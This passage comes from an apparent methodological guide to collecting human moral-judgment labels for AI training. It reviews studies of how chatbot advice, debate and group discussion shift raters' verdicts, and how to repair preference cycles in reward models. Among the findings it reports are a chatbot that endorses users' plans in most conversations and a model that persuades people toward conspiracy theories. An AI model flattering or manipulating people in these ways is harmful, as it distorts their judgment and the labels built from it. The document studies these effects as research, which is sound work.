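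In both dilemmas, participants approved of the sacrifice more often after reading advice in favor of it. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority verdict. The advice had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. But the verdicts they thought they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read. Since the advice was randomly assigned, it had probably influenced them. So a collector can't rely on raters to report whether help swayed them.

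The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. If people tend to remember advice as agreeing with their own verdict, this filter removed some of the people who rejected the advice. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people, but not how either group would have judged without advice.

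The same team's *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that 63 percent of participants in the earlier experiment approved after favorable advice and 25 percent after unfavorable advice. In its own experiment, with 1,269 people, 70 percent were willing to push the man after favorable advice and 27 percent after unfavorable advice. When the researchers removed ChatGPT's argument and left only its recommendation, the gap was at least as large, at 77 against 23 percent. Participants apparently did not weigh the argument, which suggests that raters may not ignore a weak one.

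*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's did, though it had less effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence. Penalizing raters for "inaccurate" labels could create that fear.

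More recent experiments replaced the single message with a conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one programmed to reason from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged each one after discussing it. In an experiment with 274 Americans, a third group judged the same dilemmas alone.

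Lyu's team scored the verdicts by process dissociation, which Simpson also used. This method gives separate scores for following moral rules and for favoring the better outcome. Compared with the unaided group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on rules (d = 0.77) and lower on outcomes (d = 0.75). Those who talked to the other chatbot scored higher on outcomes (d = 0.67), with no significant change on rules. Encouraging people to deliberate has had a much smaller effect on outcome scores.

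In a separate experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, then with a chatbot a week later, then alone again after another two weeks. In the final session, the groups assigned to the two chatbots still differed by d = 0.53 on rules and 0.73 on outcomes, compared with 0.90 and 0.98 right after the conversations. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalized the arguments, but the final session repeated the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their answers.

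### Challenging a verdict the rater has already given

The evidence suggests that AI-written considerations can persuade many people even after they have committed to a verdict. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults (2026)* reports that after reading an AI-written counterargument to their first judgment, 32 percent of participants reversed it in the switch dilemma and 37 percent did so in the footbridge dilemma. Those rates are more than twice what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when they simply asked people about similar dilemmas again, so noise probably explains only part of the reversals. The 2026 study did not test human-written counterarguments, which might have changed people's minds just as often.

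In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate immoral acts from 1 to 9 and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Among the 26 people with ratings in both ranges, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. The changes were still there about two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had avoided moral topics.

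Because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, its influence is hard to separate from regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low ratings drift back toward the average when people rate again. The comparison acts were rated 5.4 on average, so their stability doesn't show how extreme ratings would have changed without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but randomly choosing which direction the chatbot argued would have been more convincing.

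A chatbot not told to argue may instead agree with what people already plan to do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some received no advice. ChatGPT endorsed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

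When asked the donation question directly, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, much like the human advisers. A collector therefore can't judge the slant of an interactive adviser by questioning the model directly, and a model that adapts to the rater may just praise the draft verdict when asked to critique it.

### What checkable answers add

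AI help has worked better on questions with known answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help.

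Debate helped the judges because the models could quote the story and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real, which made a wrong answer harder to defend. In the kidney case, a debate could expose a false claim about survival rates in the same way. But no document establishes how many extra years of life outweigh three extra years of waiting. If raters move toward Anna after a debate, the researchers have no answer key for checking whether the debate improved accuracy or one debater was more persuasive.

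Even where the truth is known, persuasive AI can lead people away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The conversations substantially changed beliefs in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than people who heard the case against it did. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

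That instruction is worth including in any request for AI help, but it protects raters only against falsehoods. A text that describes Anna's 20 extra years in detail and never mentions Ben's wait can be accurate in every sentence. Leaving out open advocacy doesn't prevent a text from swaying raters either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that offered relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracies by 11.6 points, about as much as a model that did try. That effect is welcome when the facts all support one answer, but in a moral case, where they support both, whoever selects the facts may also determine the rater's verdict.

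### Exploring the choices behind an answer

One alternative is to show raters how different assumptions lead to different answers. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that arranges possible AI answers in a tree. Each branch is a choice, such as how to interpret the request or which value to put first, and the rater can go back and choose differently.

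Five computer science graduate students tried it on requests from the CoVal dataset. They ranked four answers, described the ideal one, explored the tree for about 35 minutes, and then revised their descriptions. Two changed their ideal answer. At first, one of these two wanted a reply about skin-whitening products to begin with the harm they do. Afterwards, they wanted it to give the history and ask what the user would like to know. The other three students kept their answers but added reasons, offers of help or factors to consider. Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom said greater clarity had made them less confident.

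Falling confidence could be a good sign if someone has discovered that a question is harder than it looked. But five people are too few to show how often that happens, and the study had no group that spent another 35 minutes without the tree. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. Language models wrote the tree's branches, and a rater can't choose an assumption that the tree leaves out. One student who used the system for a philosophy essay worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure" but found it helpful overall. The method seems best suited to a few disputed cases where the collector wants to know which assumption divides raters.

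### How persuasive the help could be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a chat about something else. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

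The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when a larger share of the claims was false.

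These effects fade. Among people contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters for elections, but it doesn't help with labels, which are recorded within minutes, while the effect is strongest.

Persuasion also seems much weaker when it is incidental. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that AI's persuasiveness in studies hasn't carried over to the real world.

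Paid labeling is closer to the studies' conditions than voting is, because raters can't scroll past the AI-written considerations and they answer right after reading them. People collecting labels should therefore worry more about slanted text on the rating screen than about chatbots that raters use in their spare time.

### How a slant reaches the next model

If a model helps raters judge, and a developer trains its successor on their labels, the successor learns partly from the old model's moral judgments. Lyu and colleagues' experiment demonstrates that a chatbot's moral principles can influence people's verdicts, and ordinary training on those verdicts would pass the influence on to the successor.

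A simple calculation shows how the two could build on each other. Suppose half of unaided raters favor Anna, and every new model leans c points further toward her than its labels do, because of the other text it learned from. Suppose also that raters who see the model's help move a fraction w of the way from their own position to the model's. Then

slant of the next model = c + w × (slant of the current model)

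With c = 10 and w = 0.4, the slant grows from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, and levels off at c ÷ (1 − w), or about 16.7. The value of w is a guess, but not an extreme one, since reversing ChatGPT's recommendation moved verdicts on the footbridge dilemma by 43 points out of a possible 100.

The aided labels would be 6.7 points too favorable to Anna. If the developer also used them to test the model, its slant would appear to be 10 points instead of 16.7. Using majority labels could increase the bias. If 48 percent of unaided raters favor Anna and the help adds 4 points, the majority shifts to Anna, and the next model learns to choose her almost every time.

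### Reversing the slant

To separate correction from persuasion, the collector can write two versions of the help that contain the same facts but argue for different patients. One random group reads the version for Anna, another reads the version for Ben, and a third judges unaided. If a, b and u are the shares of these groups that choose Anna, then

common shift = (a + b)/2 − u

pull = (a − b)/2

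The common shift is the change that happens whichever side the text takes. The pull is how far the choice of side moves verdicts.

Suppose many raters assume that Anna's past drinking makes her transplant likely to fail, although her doctors expect it to work as well as Ben's. Both texts state what the doctors expect. One then argues from Anna's extra years of life, and the other from Ben's longer wait. Here are three invented results:

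| | Unaided | Text for Anna | Text for Ben | Common shift | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correction | 40% | 62% | 58% | +20 | 2 |
| Mostly persuasion | 40% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Some of each | 40% | 70% | 40% | +15 | 15 |

In the last row, a collector who tested only the text for Anna would see a 30-point change and might count all of it as improvement, while one who tested only the text for Ben would conclude that the help had no effect.

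A shared shift doesn't prove that raters corrected a mistake. The argument for Anna may be better written, or both texts may lead raters to think in terms of years of life. To check, the collector can show a fourth group only the sentence about the doctors' expectations and ask every group how likely Anna's transplant is to succeed. If 55 percent of the fourth group choose Anna, and raters' estimates of her chances have risen, the missing fact can account for the whole 15-point shift in the last row. The collector should then add the sentence to the case and drop the arguments.

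A large pull also doesn't prove that raters were fooled, since an undecided rater can reasonably respond to a good argument for either patient. But the label would then depend on which argument the collector chose to show, so the unaided verdicts are safer to train on.

When raters are split almost evenly, the collector needs about 390 raters per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the two texts. Groups that size are also large enough to detect a 10-point shift common to both texts.

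### Safeguards and how to test them

Asking raters for a verdict before showing them the AI-written considerations preserves an unaided label, even if they later change it. It may also make them defend their first answer against a valid correction. The collector can test the method by having a random half of raters judge first. It is working as intended if that half shows less pull but the same common shift as the other half.

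The arguments for the two sides should be the same length and, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found, make the same number of claims. Half the raters should see Ben's argument first. The collector can also ask people who haven't judged the case which patient the combined text favors. Fixed text is safer than a chat because everyone reads the same words and a critic can inspect them. It is also less persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two OpenAI models changed opinions 41 and 52 percent more than static messages did.

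Using several models helps only if their biases differ. If every model is biased toward leaving things as they are, as Cheung, Maier and Lieder's results on omission bias suggest some are, combining their considerations won't remove that bias. Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If Claude wrote Anna's side and Grok wrote Ben's, Anna's side would be more persuasive, so each model should write both sides. The collector can then compare raters' verdicts model by model.

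A label that says "written by AI" probably won't protect raters from being swayed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), such a label had little effect, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues. But *Just the Facts* found no detectable reduction when participants were only told that the AI would try to persuade them. Showing raters the full instructions used to generate the considerations takes almost no effort, and the collector can measure whether it makes the considerations less persuasive.

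The unaided group should consist of people who have never received the AI's help. If Lyu and colleagues are right that a chatbot's influence lasts for weeks, raters who had help last week and work alone today will still show some of its slant. The comparison would then make the help look more neutral than it is.

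## Group discussion and Delphi rounds

Raters can get considerations from one another instead of from a language model. Someone who has waited for a transplant, or lived with a heavy drinker, may mention a fact nobody else in the group had thought of. Discussion also tends to make verdicts more alike, whether raters are correcting each other's mistakes or just giving in. In the main experiments on moral cases, groups gave more consequentialist verdicts than their members clearly held in private, and small groups became more extreme about as often as more moderate.

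### Two procedures

In an open discussion of the kidney case, raters know who is speaking and can answer at once:

1. Each rater judges the case alone, and the collector stores the verdict.
2. Groups of three to five raters talk for a few minutes.
3. The collector may ask for a group verdict, with the option of reporting that the group couldn't agree.
4. Each rater judges the case again in private.

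The Delphi method replaces group discussion with written rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to combine experts' estimates without a meeting, where senior or talkative people might dominate. It is unrelated to Delphi, the AI system that commented on drinking soy milk with an allergy.

1. Each rater submits a verdict and a reason under a code number.
2. The collector sends everyone the same summary, such as "12 of 20 chose Ben", followed by the reasons given for each patient.
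3. Raters answer again, and may reply to the reasons they have read.
4. The collector repeats the last two steps until a stopping rule applies.

The collector should set the stopping rule before the first round, or they will be tempted to stop when the result looks good. One reasonable rule is to stop after three rounds, or sooner if fewer than 5 percent of raters change their verdict in a round. Waiting for 80 percent agreement is worse, because the dissenters keep receiving the same summary until enough of them give up.

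### More alike and more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further that way after discussion. Psychologists have proposed two causes. One is that a group with a shared leaning produces mostly arguments for that side, so each member hears new reasons for what they already thought. The other is social comparison, in which people who want to be at least as committed as those around them discover that the others are more committed than they expected, and shift their own views to match. A review by Isenberg (1986) found evidence for both causes, with larger effects for exposure to arguments.

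Suppose five Democrats rate how wrong it was for a Republican volunteer to take down yard signs, from 0 (fine) to 10 (extremely wrong). Here are two ways in which discussion could bring them together:

| | Before | After, if they meet in the middle | After, if they polarize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

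In the last column, the ratings are closer together and the average has moved from 2 to 3.4 points above the middle of the scale. Someone collecting labels who looked only at the spread would conclude that the ratings had improved in both cases.

Polarization isn't always a mistake. Each rater may have thought of a different good reason to condemn the act, and a rater who has heard all five reasons has grounds for a stronger verdict than one who has heard only one. But five Republicans would probably have thought of excuses for the same act. If a rater's verdict depends on which group they joined, they have picked up the group's leaning as well as its reasons.

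Discussion also reduces how much information the labels contain. If N raters talk in groups of m, and the ratings of people in the same group correlate at ρ afterwards, the number of independent raters that would give an equally precise average is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 raters work in groups of five and votes within a group have a correlation of 0.6, their votes carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. A collector who still counts them as 100 independent votes will be far too confident in the result.

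### Groups and consequentialist verdicts

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, compared private and group verdicts on the same moral cases. Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), gives the details. In each case, someone breaks a moral rule for a better outcome. In one, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants rated these decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable).

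In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups judged 16 cases alone. They then discussed eight of the cases face to face, with three minutes to agree on a rating for each, and judged all 16 alone again. The group ratings were more favorable to the consequentialist decision than the private ratings before or after. The two sets of private ratings did not differ, even for the cases the groups had discussed, so people had agreed to group ratings without adopting them privately.

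In the second experiment, 70 people in 15 groups discussed eight of the cases, this time by video call. The average rating was 3.87 when people first rated alone, 4.11 when they rated as a group and 4.01 when they rated alone again. The initial rise of 0.24 points was statistically significant, but the final private ratings did not differ reliably from the first private ratings or the group ratings, so this experiment can't show whether the shift lasted.

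Keshmirian and her co-authors think that sharing a decision makes breaking a rule less stressful. Participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private stage. But they reported even less after the final private stage, when anxiety should have returned if sharing the decision was what reduced it. The researchers suggest that the calming effect carried over. Participants may also have grown used to the cases, which the second experiment can't rule out because nobody in it judged them repeatedly without a discussion.

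The ratings could also mean that groups were merely more forgiving, which would make them look more consequentialist because the person in every case chose the better outcome. A follow-up, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, separated the same three influences as the CNI model. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms or in reluctance to act. This supports the original finding but casts doubt on the idea that groups feel more comfortable breaking rules. In Ng and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who thought of reasons by themselves became more sensitive to norms.

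Replacing the raters with a panel of language models doesn't avoid the shift. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models discuss dilemmas in pairs or threes. When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, the models accepted more harm for the greater good in groups than alone, though apparently for different reasons than people do.

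If a collector stores the group's verdict as if it were five people's verdicts, the labels will therefore probably favor the total outcome slightly more than the raters do on their own. The group verdict belongs in a separate column of the database because it records what people could agree to in front of each other.

### Two-minute debates at a conference

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) analyzed much larger crowds, with 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Participants heard four moral scenarios, including one about abortion after 20 weeks. For each, they rated how acceptable the action was from 0 to 10 and how confident they felt. Between 34 and 56 percent chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario. Participants then formed groups of three and had two minutes per scenario to agree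 on a number, or write an X if they couldn't. In Buenos Aires, everyone then gave a new private rating.

In 41.1 percent of the debates, the average private rating became more extreme, and in 42.5 percent it became less extreme. The moves toward the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for the moves toward the extremes. So group polarization is common in moral debates, but someone collecting moral labels can't assume it will happen.

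Groups whose members started far apart were less likely to agree. Agreement was more likely when the people at the ends were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. The researchers call these middle members "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. The middle person's first rating also had the most influence on the group's number, which explains how agreement can produce an extreme result. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, so a group that settles near the middle rating of 9 has moved away from the center of the scale.

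Unlike the participants in Keshmirian's first experiment, many of these people changed their minds in private too. In groups that agreed, the first rating of the person at one end of the group's range helped predict the later private rating of the person at the other end. Groups that failed to agree showed no such link, and neither did 98 students who rated the scenarios twice without talking. This doesn't prove that agreeing changed people's minds, because people who are easy to persuade will both reach agreement and change their private ratings. The researchers also measured people's confidence but didn't change it, so they can't show that adding a confident moderate to a group would produce agreement.

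The Xs matter to someone collecting labels because dropping the groups with Xs would remove cases, just as dropping raters who disagree with themselves does. The remaining labels would come disproportionately from people who held their strong views loosely. Confident moderates would also have the most say, and their confidence doesn't make a middling verdict correct.

*"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas* (2020), another study of groups facing moral dilemmas, found that minority members influenced how consequentialist the group's verdict was, while majority influence had no significant effect. A tally of members' views before a discussion may therefore be a poor predictor of the group's verdict.

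Longer discussions can change opinions without polarizing them. In a deliberative poll, organizers recruit a random sample of the public, send out balanced briefing papers, and run moderated discussions in mixed groups, with experts available to answer questions. In 2019, one such event, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered US voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group and found large changes in opinion that brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. Because the event combined briefing papers, experts, moderators and mixed groups, we can't tell which of them prevented polarization. Holding a weekend event for each batch of labels would be impractical, but label collectors could easily use mixed groups and a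 balanced page of facts.

### Better labels or just more agreement?

Some labeling projects treat agreement as the goal. For *PsyGUARD* (2024), a system that detects suicide risk in counseling texts, three people labeled each text and had to discuss it if they gave three different labels. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like the model stability score, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They sent each batch back for revision until it scored at least 0.6. This procedure guarantees a high final score, whether the raters corrected their errors or learned to guess what the others would say.

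*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) points out that agreement scores don't show whether a label measures what it is supposed to. Its raters debated the label definitions and added examples from their own lives. Such discussions can help fix vague instructions. If half the raters think "wrong" means "illegal", a short discussion will reveal it, and the collector can rewrite the question for everyone.

Discussion can also give raters facts they lack. For example, a local rater may know that a harmless-looking word is a threat. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labeling methods, reports that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71 percent, and says that only discussion among local experts can resolve it.

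Accuracy is easiest to test on questions with known answers. ScienceAlert describes a study in which groups were more accurate when they worked through a problem together than when researchers pooled the members' first guesses. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant labeling study, although its raters never spoke to each other. Each of 133 US crowd workers labeled one product review as sarcastic or not, and decided whether one sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. They then discussed each label with a chatbot that asked Socratic questions, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the chatbot not to use outside knowledge.

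They compared the results with those of Schaekermann and colleagues (2018), whose raters had discussed the same items with other people:

| | Chatbot questioner | Discussion with other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on place sentences | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Changed their answer on sarcasm | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Final accuracy on place sentences | 64.8% | 48.9% |

Accuracy here means matching a known answer, but only for 21 of the 40 place sentences. Sarcasm had no answer key, and the difference in how many people changed their answer about it could be due to chance. The chatbot's accuracy figure is based on 71 labels, so its standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. The two sets of raters also worked years apart and were not randomly assigned to their conditions. Some labels in the older study were for items with too little disagreement to need discussion, which lowers the expected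 share of changed answers.

Most of the changed answers on place sentences went from "stated" to "not stated". Repeated requests for evidence may make people stricter about what counts as stated. That helps if the official answers are strict. In a moral case, though, the same questioning might make raters reluctant to condemn anyone, and there would be no answer key to check whether they had gone too far. Raters also became more confident after talking to the chatbot, but their confidence isn't evidence of accuracy on the sarcasm task and wouldn't be on a moral one.

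The chatbot's clearest advantage is speed. Labeling and discussing two items took about 15 minutes. Khadar and colleagues note that some raters in the older study needed up to four hours for ten items, partly because people had to be online at the same time.

### Group statements written by an AI mediator

An AI mediator writes statements designed to be acceptable to a divided group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had people write their opinions on a political or social question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. Participants saw the leading drafts, criticized the winning one and received a revised version. They exchanged no messages with each other, so the process resembles a Delphi round whose end product is the summary.

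*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes the results: more than 5,700 people took part, they often preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less polarized afterwards. Tessler's team analyzed the wording of the statements and found that successful ones included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. This wording is encouraging, but dissenters can see their objection mentioned and still reject the conclusion. People's own positions also converged, which could mean that some minority views had disappeared.

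High ratings are weak evidence that the group reasoned well. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the procedure shows a model can write statements people rank highly, but that the quality of deliberation depends on whether it improves what people know and understand. A statement can also win approval by being vague. Anna's and Ben's supporters could all endorse "Both waiting time and expected benefit matter", which doesn't say who should get the kidney.

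Average ratings can hide a dissatisfied minority too. If 80 people give a statement 6 out of 7 and 20 give it 1, the average is 5, which is higher than that of a statement everyone rates 4.8. Anyone who uses a mediator should report the minority's ratings separately and check whether dissenters' private verdicts changed.

Later work has tried AI-led discussion with one person at a time. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants, in which a chatbot prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position. Compared with reflective writing and two other AI exercises, this made extreme positions on one gun policy more moderate. But a more moderate position can be less correct, as when someone moves from "slavery is extremely wrong" to "slavery is somewhat wrong".

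### Setting up a discussion

The collector should keep every rater's first verdict, because it can't be recovered once the raters have talked. The collector should also record each rater's final private verdict, any group verdict, and any dissenters' reasons. Compared with a record that just says "Ben", a developer would find it far more useful to have "Ben, 3–2 before discussion and 4–1 after, with one dissent because the doctors expect Anna to live longer".

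Random assignment often produces one-sided groups. If half the raters are Democrats and half are Republicans, a quarter of groups of three will contain only one party, and so will about 6 percent of groups of five. Assigning places in each group by party easily prevents this. Mixed groups also put less pressure on raters to please their own side. That pressure can grow when people expect to explain themselves.

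Anonymity makes it harder for a confident or high-status person to dominate, which is a good reason to prefer Delphi rounds for political cases. Raters may still follow the majority, because they can see the majority's view in the summary. The collector can test whether raters respond to numbers or reasons by randomly assigning them to see the vote count, the reasons, both, or neither. If the count alone moves verdicts as far as the full summary does, raters are probably conforming, and the collector should leave the count out. The reasons should appear in the raters' own words, since anyone who rewrites them, including a language model, can bias the summary.

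Some groups of 20 will lean toward Anna and others toward Ben by luck. As a further test, the collector can give each new rater a real summary from a randomly chosen group and compare the verdicts in the same way as for AI-written arguments. Verdicts that follow whichever summary a rater received depend on luck. But if all the summaries shift verdicts in the same direction, the shift may reflect something that most groups noticed, and the collector can look for it in the written reasons.

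Testing open discussion requires more people than these written tests do. If changes in verdict correlate at 0.6 within discussion groups of five, a test that requires 300 raters per condition when people work alone would require about 1,000 in the discussion condition.

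## Repairing contradictory comparisons after collection

After discussions and second verdicts, a collector may have thousands of comparisons between AI answers and no practical way to bring the raters back. Some of these comparisons will contradict each other. In the case of the employee who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for padding expenses, reply A advises reporting the colleague, B advises talking to the colleague first, and C advises staying out of it. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their verdicts form a preference cycle, and no ranking of the replies fits all three verdicts. Several methods will still produce a ranking. They work well when the cycle is accidental, but a cycle can also come from people who disagree for good reasons, and then the ranking comes partly from the method rather than from the raters' preferences.

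### Why one score per reply can't represent a cycle

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models assumes transitivity. It gives each reply a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point means winning 73 percent of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of A beating B, log(P ÷ (1 − P)), equal r_A − r_B. Around a loop these differences must cancel:

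(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a Bradley–Terry model would need all three score differences to be positive, which is impossible because they sum to zero. If each option wins two-thirds of the verdicts against the next, the model fits best by giving all three equal scores and predicting 50 percent for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test set of cyclic preferences in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and found that a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better on it than random guessing.

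### Cycles from noise alone

A rater who firmly ranks the replies A, B, C can still produce a cycle by accident. Suppose each of the three comparisons comes out wrong with probability p. A cycle appears if only the comparison between A and C is wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)², or if only the other two are wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p). The sum is

p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

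At p = 0.1, this is 9 percent. If the rater tosses a coin every time, it is 25 percent.

Most wrong answers don't cause cycles. At p = 0.1, at least one of the three comparisons is wrong 27 percent of the time, and two-thirds of these faulty triples are still consistent. If the rater reverses only A and B, for example, the answers form the ranking B, A, C. Removing every cycle therefore leaves most of these errors in place.

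Published cycle rates come mostly from language models acting as judges. In *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models compared every pair in sets of four answers, and cycles appeared in 5.0 percent of the sets judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2 percent of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. If all comparisons were equally error-prone, an error rate of only 2 to 3 percent would produce that many cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports cycles in 64 percent of the ten-answer sets GPT-4o judged for coding problems and 38 percent of those for math problems. These last two rates are so high partly because a set of ten answers contains 120 triples, while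 a set of four contains only four.

Counting cyclic triples makes datasets of different sizes easier to compare. If a judge compares every pair among n options, and option i wins wᵢ times,

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

For the three replies, each of which wins once, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied this old formula to models that ranked people for homeless services and emergency care. Llama's comparisons were the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. The two measures can give different results because a judge can follow one ranking throughout a run, producing no cycles, and then follow a different ranking in the next run.

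### Re-asking, weighting and deleting

If the raters are still available, the collector can send them the same three comparisons again, mixed with other cases. A rater with a stable ranking and a 10 percent error rate has a 9 percent chance of producing a cycle again. A rater with cyclic preferences and the same error rate has a 73 percent chance of repeating the same cycle (0.9³). The difference between these probabilities is smaller for close calls, where error rates are higher. The collector should also repeat some triples that didn't produce cycles, because those contain most of the errors.

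Another repair gives reliable raters more influence. If there is a correct answer and raters err independently, the best weight for the vote of a rater who is right with probability q is log(q ÷ (1 − q)). One rater who is right 90 percent of the time then counts for slightly more than five who are right 60 percent of the time. For moral labels nobody knows q, so a collector would have to estimate it from how often raters repeat their own verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such checks miss differences in interpretation. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look as reliable as one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive." The weights therefore favor consistent raters, including those who are consistently prejudiced.

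A collector who has only the finished data can delete the fewest comparisons needed to remove all cycles:

1. For each pair, draw an arrow from the preferred reply to the other one, with a weight such as the margin of votes.
2. Find the order of replies in which the backward-pointing arrows have the smallest total weight.
3. Delete those arrows.

The second step is hard because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of replies. Ten replies have 3.6 million orders, and 20 have more than two quintillion. Both Hu and colleagues and Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a shortcut from 1993. It puts replies that never lose at the front and replies that never win at the back. When no such reply remains, it takes the one with the most wins minus losses and repeats the process with the rest.

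Deleting contradictory comparisons makes sense if a true ranking exists and most comparisons agree with it. Hu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the method will almost certainly preserve the true ranking once enough judges contribute. But the proof assumes a true ranking, so it can't show that one exists.

### Splitting the data into a ranking and a cycle

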